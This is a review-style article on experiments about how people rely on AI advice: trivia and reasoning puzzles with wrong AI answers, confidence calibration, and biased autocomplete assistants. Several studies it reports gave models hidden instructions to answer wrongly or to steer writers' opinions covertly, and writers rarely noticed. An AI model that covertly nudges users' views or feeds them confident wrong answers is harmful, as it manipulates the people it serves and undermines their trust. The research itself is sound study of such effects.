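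In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash model, though they did not see its name. Everyone could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so from Study 1b onwards the researchers showed one of its three stored replies to each question, chosen at random.

Study 2 added confidence ratings from 0 to 100. It also added payoffs for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the payoffs at every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. The percentages below are shares of all six questions.

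| Study | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

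In Study 2 without stakes, people without AI were 29.6% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI were 75.9% confident and got 10% right. The AI's answers raised confidence while lowering scores, as one would expect if people judge an answer largely by their general opinion of the tool. On the LSAT problems, by contrast, ChatGPT had raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount.

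Most participants seem to have copied the AI's answers. In Study 2 without stakes, they asked for its advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. By the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 stored replies was right (the turtle is green) and another was partly right (it said the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wore white shirts with blue trim instead of red). Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored between 6% and 11% on average, and AI users without stakes scored between 7% and 11%.

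Because AI users answered more questions but got fewer right, Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people gave up answers "they knew, or could have reached". Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses. The answer key accepts green, brown or blue for the turtle and "a car" for Monica's vehicle, so people could score without seeing either film. Replacing a lucky guess with a wrong AI answer lowers the score as much as replacing a known answer, but it doesn't mean the person gave up something they knew.

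Press coverage made the pattern look more uniform than it was. In *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Constantin (2026) reported together that declining to answer fell from 44% to 3% and that confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The first result comes from Study 1b and the second from Study 2, where declining fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few declined in Study 2 even without AI.

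### Stakes and unsolicited advice

Before Study 2, the researchers predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but less so when AI was available. This interaction did not appear in any of the three studies with stakes. In Study 2, money had no clear effect on declining in either group. In Study 3, it raised declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it. In Study 4, the increase was 5 points without AI, which could have been due to chance, and 6 points with it.

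Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI and financial stakes acted largely independently. That is true in percentage points, but in relative terms money had more effect on the AI users. In Study 3, it more than quadrupled the rate at which they declined to answer, from 1.7% to 7.8%, while the rate without AI rose by about a quarter. The estimates are also imprecise, and the margin of error in Study 3 ranges from AI weakening the effect of money by 11 percentage points to AI strengthening it by 5.

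Money had a clearer effect on how people used the advice. It led them to ask for advice on fewer questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and to get more answers right. In Study 4 they could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, yet money still doubled their score from 7% to 14%, so they must sometimes have rejected it. The researchers did not record whether people looked answers up elsewhere. If many had, money should also have helped people without AI, but it didn't in Studies 3 and 4.

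Unrequested AI advice reduced "I don't know" responses as much as requested advice did. This matters because search engines and writing assistants increasingly show AI suggestions by default. It also makes it unlikely that people said "I don't know" less often only because they felt committed to using advice they had made the effort to request.

### Did the threshold for answering change?

One interpretation that Marcoccia and colleagues offer is that people need to feel less sure before they answer when an AI has given them a fluent reply. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, this would be a lower criterion. The payoffs in Study 2 allow a rough test. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the average gain from giving it, in cents, is

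10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is zero at p = 0.5, so people should expect to earn money by answering only when their confidence is above 50%. With money at stake, AI users reported an average confidence of 73.5%. At that confidence, the expected value of an answer was 4.7 cents, while declining earned nothing. Their average confidence was above both 50% and the 61% threshold that the Haifa students used under equal payoffs, so a lower threshold isn't needed to explain why they rarely declined.

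Their confidence was the larger problem. Only about 18% of the answers they gave were right, so they lost an average of 6.5 cents per answer. Something similar happened with the deceptive questions in Haifa, where the students' criterion stayed about the same but their confidence misled them.

People without AI seem to have answered too readily, given how unsure they were. Their average confidence was 37.7%, but they declined only 21% of the questions. Even if they rated every declined question at zero, their confidence in the answers they gave would average about 48%, so they must have given many answers they thought were probably wrong. The risk of losing ten cents may have been too small to deter them. Over six questions, they stood to lose about 7 cents on average and AI users about 38 cents, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

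The test is rough because averages don't show how confident people were in each answer. AI users answered 98% of the questions, probably including some on which they were less than 50% confident, and their threshold for answering may have fallen for those. They also rated their confidence after answering, and committing to an answer may have made them more confident in it. A better test would compare how often people with and without AI decline to answer at the same level of confidence. Another would make the penalty for a wrong answer ten times the reward for a right one. People who are 74% confident should then decline, and if AI users kept answering, that would be evidence of a problem with their threshold.

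The AI also gave people an answer they could use. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person with no idea declines to answer because they have only a wild guess, which they judge to have almost no chance of being right. A chatbot replaces that guess with a specific answer from a source the person may think is usually right. People would then decline less often even if they judged probabilities and applied their criterion for answering exactly as before.

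### Whether it was reasonable to trust the AI

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that when participants said "I don't know" less often, they cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, because they did not see the model's name and had little reason to suspect that someone had picked the questions to make it fail. If a chatbot is right about most questions of this kind, accepting its answers is a good policy, even though it failed on these six questions.

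On 9 July 2026 the researchers put the questions to three other models, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong, but by the researchers' answer key ChatGPT and Gemini got the other five questions right and Claude got three of them right. Together the models gave 13 right answers out of 18, or 72%, close to the participants' average confidence of about 75%. The comparison is loose because each model answered each question only once, but it suggests that the participants' confidence might have been about right for a more accurate model.

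The experiments show that people relied on the AI and would have done better on these questions without it. They don't show that people trust AI too much in general, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the rate of declining to answer falls as far when the AI is usually right. Shaw and Nave varied whether the AI was right in their experiments on what they call "cognitive surrender", but they did not measure how often people declined to answer. The film participants knew they were using AI, since in the first four experiments they had to request its advice, but they failed to notice how often it was wrong.

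### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Step 3.5 Flash gave a confident answer when it should have said "I don't know", so an obvious remedy is an AI that withholds doubtful advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reported how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. People picked an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their choice, but never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

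One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw the message "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions. The researchers picked those two at random, so the message was unrelated to how difficult the decision was. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended to everyone a good option that was different from the one they had chosen.

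The effect on those last decisions depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The 115 people with the highest self-ratings changed their choice in response to 38.2% of recommendations when the AI had always advised, and 53.3% when it had sometimes declined. Among the other 340, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The effect did not depend on how well people chose before seeing any advice, so their opinion of their skill apparently mattered rather than the skill itself.

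Sometimes getting no advice from the AI seems to have kept self-rated experts from accepting its advice less over time. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on but only 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes gave no advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental burden, since the self-rated experts found the tasks less taxing when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But they estimate that reduced burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in these people's acceptance. Disagreement is another possible cause. In the first six decisions, the AI disagreed about three times with people who always received advice and about once with those in the other group. The researchers found no sign that disagreement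 made the self-rated experts less willing to accept advice, but only 55 of them were in the group that always received advice, so this is a weak check.

The experiment found no evidence that people judged themselves better when the AI sometimes declined to make a recommendation. Such an AI did not measurably change their confidence in their own choices or in its recommendations. Participants had to choose an option every time, so the experiment could not test whether an AI like this would make people more willing to say "I don't know".

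The AI's silence also made people's choices worse, because the advice it withheld would have been good. Over the four decisions in which the AI could decline, 83% of final choices were good, compared with 91% when it always advised. On the last two decisions the figures were 86% and 87%, so no later overall gain made up for this, although the self-rated experts' choices did improve relative to other people's. An AI that withheld mostly bad advice would do less harm to its users' choices, but it would have to identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

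## Reasoning problems with hidden AI errors: how fluent answers raise confidence

The AI in the film experiments was nearly always wrong, so those experiments could not show whether people's confidence depends on the AI being right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether the AI was right from one problem to the next. People did much better when it was right, but they were about equally confident either way.

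### An assistant that was right half the time

The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In Study 1, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o that they could use freely or ignore. Shaw and Nave had given the model hidden instructions to return, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

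In Study 2 (485 people) and Study 3 (450 people), everyone had the chat window for all but one problem, which served as the unaided comparison. About half of the people in Study 2 had only 30 seconds per problem. About half of those in Study 3 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each problem whether their answer was right.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For Study 2, the two AI columns include only people who used the chat at least twice.

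| Study | Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| 2 | No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per problem | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| 3 | No payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | Payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Participants in Study 1 consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did well on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to.

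The AI's errors did less harm than the 80% figure suggests, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. When the AI was set to be wrong, participants consulted it on 53% of problems and followed it on 80% of those, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42% of problems. Yet they were only 14 percentage points less accurate than people working alone. On balance, about a third of the wrong answers they took from the AI replaced a right answer, and they would probably have got the rest wrong anyway.

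Even those other errors were avoidable, since anyone can check a price of 10 cents by adding up the two items. The film participants had no similar way to check what the AI told them, so Shaw and Nave's results are better evidence of overreliance.

### Confidence that did not follow accuracy

At the end of Study 1, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers. Confidence averaged 77% with AI and 65% without. It was not measurably lower among people whose AI had been wrong more often.

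Shaw and Nave stress that confidence rose with AI even though about half of its answers were wrong. Average accuracy also rose, to about 51% with AI compared with 46% without it, because the AI's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from about 20 to about 26 percentage points, but these estimates are rough enough that the true increase could be close to zero. In Study 3, where people rated each answer separately, confidence averaged 82% with AI and 78% without, while accuracy was about 56% and 53%, so AI hardly changed overconfidence by that measure.

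AI help had a clearer effect on how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In Study 3, people answered 74% of problems correctly when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong, but their confidence was about 82% in both cases, with no measurable difference. They were therefore overconfident by about 8 points when the AI was right and 44 points when it was wrong. Their confidence ratings were still somewhat informative, since an answer rated ten points higher had 22% better odds of being right, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%.

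### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The 30-second limit in Study 2 lowered unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. When they combined their studies, the limit reduced accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and with a correct AI. A correct AI therefore raised people's scores without making them less sensitive to time pressure. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that it "buffered" the effect of time pressure, and people who used a correct AI under the limit did score far higher than people who worked alone with no limit. People consulted the AI on 50% of problems with the limit and 54% without it, so they did not turn to it more often when they were short of time.

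Payment and feedback had a more useful effect. People rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart and had not simply lost trust in the AI.

Much of this improvement may have come from thinking harder about the puzzles in general. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when people had no AI, compared with 15 points when the AI was wrong. The gap between people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong shrank only from 38 points to about 35. Study 3 gave the same people both payment and feedback, so its results cannot show which of them helped.

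### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately delegates part of the work and keeps thinking about the problem. Two people might submit the same chatbot reply to the same question, but only the one who accepted it without evaluating it would have surrendered.

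This idea is part of a larger theory by Shaw and Nave. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a "System 3" outside the brain that can support or replace the other two. Their experimental results do not depend on whether this describes a chatbot well.

The researchers could not observe how carefully people examined an answer, so they inferred it from what people submitted after consulting an AI that was wrong. If someone followed the AI's answer, the researchers counted it as surrender (73% of these cases across the three studies). If someone rejected the AI's answer and solved the problem correctly, they counted it as offloading (20%). In the other 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the problem wrong.

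These categories match the definitions only loosely. Someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing would count as surrendering, while anyone who dismissed the AI's answer and solved the puzzle alone would count as offloading, despite using none of its work. The 73% is best read as the rate at which people accepted wrong answers, perhaps sometimes after careful thought.

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a person may do best by deferring to a system that is usually right. They also suggest that people may not know when or why they have deferred, and may mistake the AI's reasoning for their own. Their experiments did not test this second suggestion, because they measured accuracy and confidence but not what participants believed the AI had contributed.

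### The feeling of rightness

Shaw and Nave propose that people accept the AI's answers because fluent, confident text weakens the signals that would normally prompt them to think again. Ackerman and Thompson's *Meta-Reasoning* (2017) describes how such signals work when people reason alone. It extends Nelson and Narens's model of monitoring and control from memory to problem solving.

Many problems bring an answer to mind almost at once. According to Ackerman and Thompson, this answer comes with a feeling of rightness, a sense of how likely it is to be correct. When the feeling is strong, people spend little time reconsidering the answer and rarely change it. They think longer and are more likely to change it when the feeling is weak. The feeling therefore helps determine whether people check an answer at all, so a misleading one can leave an error unchecked.

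To study this, researchers ask people to give the first answer that occurs to them, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider. In *Matching bias on the selection task* (2013), 104 people did this with a puzzle that asks which cards they would need to turn over to test a rule. People tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions, whether or not those cards are informative. Participants gave these matching answers faster than others, felt surer of them and reconsidered them less. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues also found that the speed of a first answer predicted how right it felt. They distinguished this speed from another kind of fluency, how easily people can read the problem.

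According to the entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, feelings such as ease are reliable only because they have accompanied success or failure on similar tasks in the past. That connection is much weaker with a chatbot, which can produce a wrong answer as quickly and smoothly as a right one. People who get stuck halfway through a calculation have a reason to doubt the result, but they may never notice the difficult step if they read a finished calculation instead. How easy the answer is to read reflects how well the chatbot writes and is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

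People who work without AI may also sense afterwards that they have made a mistake. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments, some using the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which people felt more strongly that they had made an error after wrong answers than after right ones. A convincing explanation from an AI might remove that doubt. This would fit Shaw and Nave's finding that people were equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. However, Shaw and Nave did not report whether people without AI felt less sure of their wrong answers.

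The AI's wrong answers in the study were easy to read, and they also matched the wrong answers people are tempted to give. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" would see what looked like a second opinion supporting it, and agreement can raise confidence even when a text is hard to read.

### Longer explanations and stated certainty

Changing one feature of the text at a time is a better way to find out what makes an AI's answer convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varying the length of the explanation and the certainty it expressed. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions, on subjects from physics to entertainment, with an answer from one of three language models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

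People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of about 0.6 for each model. The models' probabilities, which participants did not see, separated right from wrong answers better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at judging the answers.

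In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations were either long, short, or limited to the answer and the statement of certainty. For one model, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

Longer explanations made people more confident that the AI was right, but no better at telling when it was. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, with moderate statistical evidence of no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy.

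Participants may have found the longer explanations more convincing because they assumed that a system able to give a detailed explanation probably knew the answer. That is a fair assumption about many people, but it did not help with these models. The result is often attributed to fluency, but a 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word one, so if ease of reading were the main cue, the shorter text should have been more convincing.

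Stated certainty also had a strong effect. For all three models, people's confidence was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure". This helps only if the wording reflects the probability the model assigned to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and had a higher AUC than with ordinary explanations.

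Better monitoring did not lead to better answers, however. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their scores did not rise when the wording was matched to the model's probability. They could now recognise more of the doubtful answers, but they lacked the knowledge to correct them. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

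Participants rated their confidence in the AI's answers, not in their own ability. The two are closely related when someone adopts an answer, but a person can be sure that a chatbot is right and still know that they could not have solved the problem. The experiment shows that people's confidence in an answer moves towards the certainty the AI expresses, but not whether their confidence in their own ability moves with it.

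### Does advice make people surer of themselves?

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants to write plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could win $10 for the most complete plan for each event. They rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7 before and after writing each plan.

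In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. They asked for it on 81% of events, and more often when they had low confidence in themselves or high confidence in the AI. Self-confidence increased more among people who declined the advice than among those who took it. This comparison can't show whether the advice caused the difference, because the people who declined it may have differed from the start.

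The second study therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or none on two of the four events. Those who received advice became more confident in the AI than those who did not, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice also raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence is weak. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups (p = .999).

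Their conclusion rests on an interaction that was only just statistically significant (p = .042). Self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence afterwards less strongly in people who saw advice (slope 0.68) than in people who didn't (0.79). Since the two groups had equal averages, someone who began one standard deviation below average would end 0.68 below it with advice and 0.79 below it without, so advice would leave them slightly surer of themselves. It would make someone who began one standard deviation above average less sure by the same amount. If the interaction is real, advice brought people's self-confidence closer together without raising it overall.

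People who copied more of the advice were also more confident in themselves afterward. But the researchers did not control how much anyone copied, and people may have copied more when the advice matched their own ideas. Receiving advice also did not make people more confident about planning a later event without it.

The study gives clearer evidence that people checked the advice too little. On average, plans written with advice covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written without it. But the researchers had deleted three important steps from each piece of advice, and people who saw the advice included only 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. Participants may have stopped looking for missing steps because the long, orderly list looked complete. Even so, their self-confidence before the task predicted how complete their plans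 were about as well with advice as without.

### Ease or a reasonable belief?

None of these three sets of AI experiments varied fluency alone. Shaw and Nave varied whether people had access to an AI and whether its answers were correct. Colombatto and colleagues compared advice with no advice, and Steyvers and colleagues varied the text's length and stated certainty. The claim that fluent text raised confidence in these studies is an inference from research on other tasks.

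Ackerman and Thompson note that much of that research is itself correlational. When a quick answer feels right, the speed may have caused the feeling, or familiarity with the problem may have caused both. They cite an exception in which experimenters varied the delay between an anagram and a proposed solution, then asked people to judge the solution. Controlling the delay allowed the experimenters to show that speed itself affected people's judgements. The task resembles reading a chatbot's reply because someone else supplied the solution, but an anagram solution is a single word with no argument to evaluate.

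In *Harder Than You Think*, people judged their own performance more accurately when help arrived after a delay. Colombatto and colleagues also cite research in which people treated the speed of an internet search as a sign of how well they would later remember the information. Both findings suggest that quick help can mislead people about their own abilities, but neither shows that fluent wording makes them accept a false answer.

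A simpler explanation is that people believe AI is usually right and are confident for that reason. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves describe following AI advice as "usually rational". Shaw and Nave's results show how useful it can be even when the AI often fails. In Study 1, a right AI raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14. If p is the share of problems on which the AI is right, people break even when

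25p = 14(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.36. As long as people used the AI in the same way, having it would therefore raise their scores on such puzzles whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. Most people who use a chatbot for short puzzles could reasonably expect it to do better than that.

This explanation also accounts for why people were equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. Someone who trusts a chatbot because of its general record has the same reason to trust every answer, so they can't pick out the wrong ones. The explanation also fits the finding that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and it accounts for both results without assuming any feeling of ease.

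A general belief in the AI's accuracy cannot explain the effect of length, because people believed the same AI more when it wrote more, even though it expressed the same certainty. They must have been responding to something in the text itself. They may have mistakenly taken detail as a sign of knowledge, rather than relying on a feeling of ease.

Shaw and Nave see their feedback study as a further test of whether people defer to an AI because they think it is accurate. If they do, learning of its errors should make them defer less. Participants who received feedback and payment still followed 58% of the AI's wrong answers. But they had only six problems with AI, and it gave wrong answers on about three. If they consulted it about half the time, as people did in the other studies, most would have seen it fail only once or twice, which is little reason to give up a belief formed over months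 of ordinary use.

An experiment could test whether confidence comes from ease or from a general belief about AI. All participants would see identically worded answers, some immediately and some after a delay, and half would also learn how often the AI was right. If ease raises confidence, the immediate answers should seem more convincing even to people who know the AI's record. If confidence comes from a general belief about AI, the delay should have little effect and learning the record should have a large one.

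## Writing with a biased assistant: changes of opinion that writers did not notice

People also use AI to write about questions with no right answer, such as whether social media is good for society, and they may not notice that their opinion has changed. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provided the first experimental evidence that an autocomplete tool can change opinions on a public issue. Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers followed it in 2026 with two experiments on other issues.

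### Posts about social media

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion of whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant. When they paused for about a second and a half, it suggested how to continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word. The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-3 model. For one group, the model had hidden instructions to explain why social media was good, and for the other, why it was bad. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

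A separate group of 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. People writing alone praised social media in 28% of their sentences and criticised it in 38%. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. But the researchers counted sentences, not paragraphs, and their figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than probabilities. If the figures are odds ratios, the favourable assistant raised praise from 28% to about 44% of sentences, and the critical one raised criticism from 38% to about 55%.

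Haste explains part of the assistant's influence. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted posts by 0.38 when people finished within 160 seconds and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. But few people accepted everything it suggested. On average, writers wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

Participants then answered a survey, though they were not asked about social media's overall value straight after the writing task. Among people who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Average opinion moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Both shifts are small; the larger would move someone from the middle of the unaided group to about its 59th percentile.

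### What the writers noticed

Only 10% of participants who shared the biased assistant's view, and 30% of those who opposed it, disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, 34% of those who shared its view and about 20% of those who opposed it agreed.

These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. Someone can find suggestions reasonable and still notice that they are one-sided, but the question did not separate the two. Many of the people who denied being influenced may also have been right. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by only ten percentage points. Perhaps one person in ten changed their answer and the rest correctly reported no change, or perhaps nearly everyone's opinion shifted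 slightly without their noticing. Comparing the opinions of people who denied being influenced with those of people who admitted it would help show which happened.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before the task, in case stating an opinion beforehand made people stick to it. These recalled opinions also differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant people had used. Since the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, the groups' real earlier opinions should have been about equal. If that figure, like the others, compares each assistant with no assistant, people's memory of their old opinion had moved about two-thirds as far as their current opinion. They would then not have noticed most of the change.

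### Five more issues

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two later experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, a second had GPT-3.5 autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. On a five-point scale, people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone.

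In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they did not have to rely on participants' memory of their earlier views. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. For those given an assistant, GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved towards the AI's position, while those of people without it did not.

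About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they were not a random group. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true in the first experiment, those who accepted nothing probably began further from the AI's position than average, so their initial opinions are less likely to explain the shift.

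### Agreeing with one sentence at a time

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what writers were thinking by having 19 people write about social media with a similar biased assistant. Right afterwards, they showed each person a replay of the session and asked about particular moments in it.

Many participants said that suggestions appeared while they were still working out what to say. They stopped thinking about their own next point and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. They often kept it if they agreed, or if it merely didn't contradict their views. They felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One participant denied that the AI had had any influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

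These writers monitored their text one sentence at a time. A person may sincerely agree both that social media spreads false news and that it keeps friends in touch. If the assistant offers only statements of the first kind, the writer can agree with every one and still produce a one-sided post. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". This person never had to give up a belief, so there was no moment of disagreement to mark the change. To notice the slant, writers would have had to think of what the suggestions left out. The people who planned events with advice from GPT-4 had similar trouble noticing steps that Colombatto and colleagues had deleted.

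Writers also put suggestions into their own words and added examples from their own lives, which made the text feel more personal and may make it harder to remember later where an idea came from. Two participants who disliked a suggestion argued against it, so even they wrote about a topic the assistant had raised.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The average session lasted just over four minutes, and suggestions were on the screen for nearly two of those minutes. Unaided writers paused long enough that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds, so reading and judging the suggestions must have taken up at least part of the difference. When writers saw a suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were nearly four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in words they had written without the AI were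 65% higher.

Some of this link must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued what they had typed and would often suggest more on a topic they had already chosen. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one gave more to global connections. People in both assistant groups could reject any suggestion but not choose which ones they saw.

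### Plausible reasons and real causes

Long before AI, psychologists had found people mistaken about the causes of their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked to explain one, they use a general theory of what would plausibly cause it. Their explanation is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

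In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Students in another study made the opposite error. They thought that a vivid passage had made an extract from a novel more moving, although the extract had the same effect on people who read it without the passage.

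Another of their studies is closer to autocomplete. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Seeing related pairs first doubled how often they gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of the students could remember nearly all of the pairs, but they didn't connect them with their answers, which they explained in other ways, for example by saying that their mother used Tide.

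Nisbett and Wilson also described people who failed to notice that their opinions had changed. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views. The students' opinions moved towards the essays, but they reported having held the new opinion a week earlier. In a study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, school pupils discussed busing, the transport of children between districts to integrate schools, with a persuasive student who was secretly working for the researchers. The pupils changed their minds and misremembered their old opinions, even though they knew the researchers had a record of them. The shifted memories in the social media experiment fit this pattern.

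On this account, a writer who says "the assistant didn't influence me" is relying on a belief about how influence works. Most people probably think of persuasion as someone making an argument and the listener giving in. A tool that finishes sentences doesn't fit that description, and rejecting some of its suggestions seems to writers to prove their independence.

The argument has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The main reply is that people report much more accurately on choices they have thought about. In Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, such as size for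 homes or plot quality for films, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they calculated from the choices. For a typical person, reported and actual weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films.

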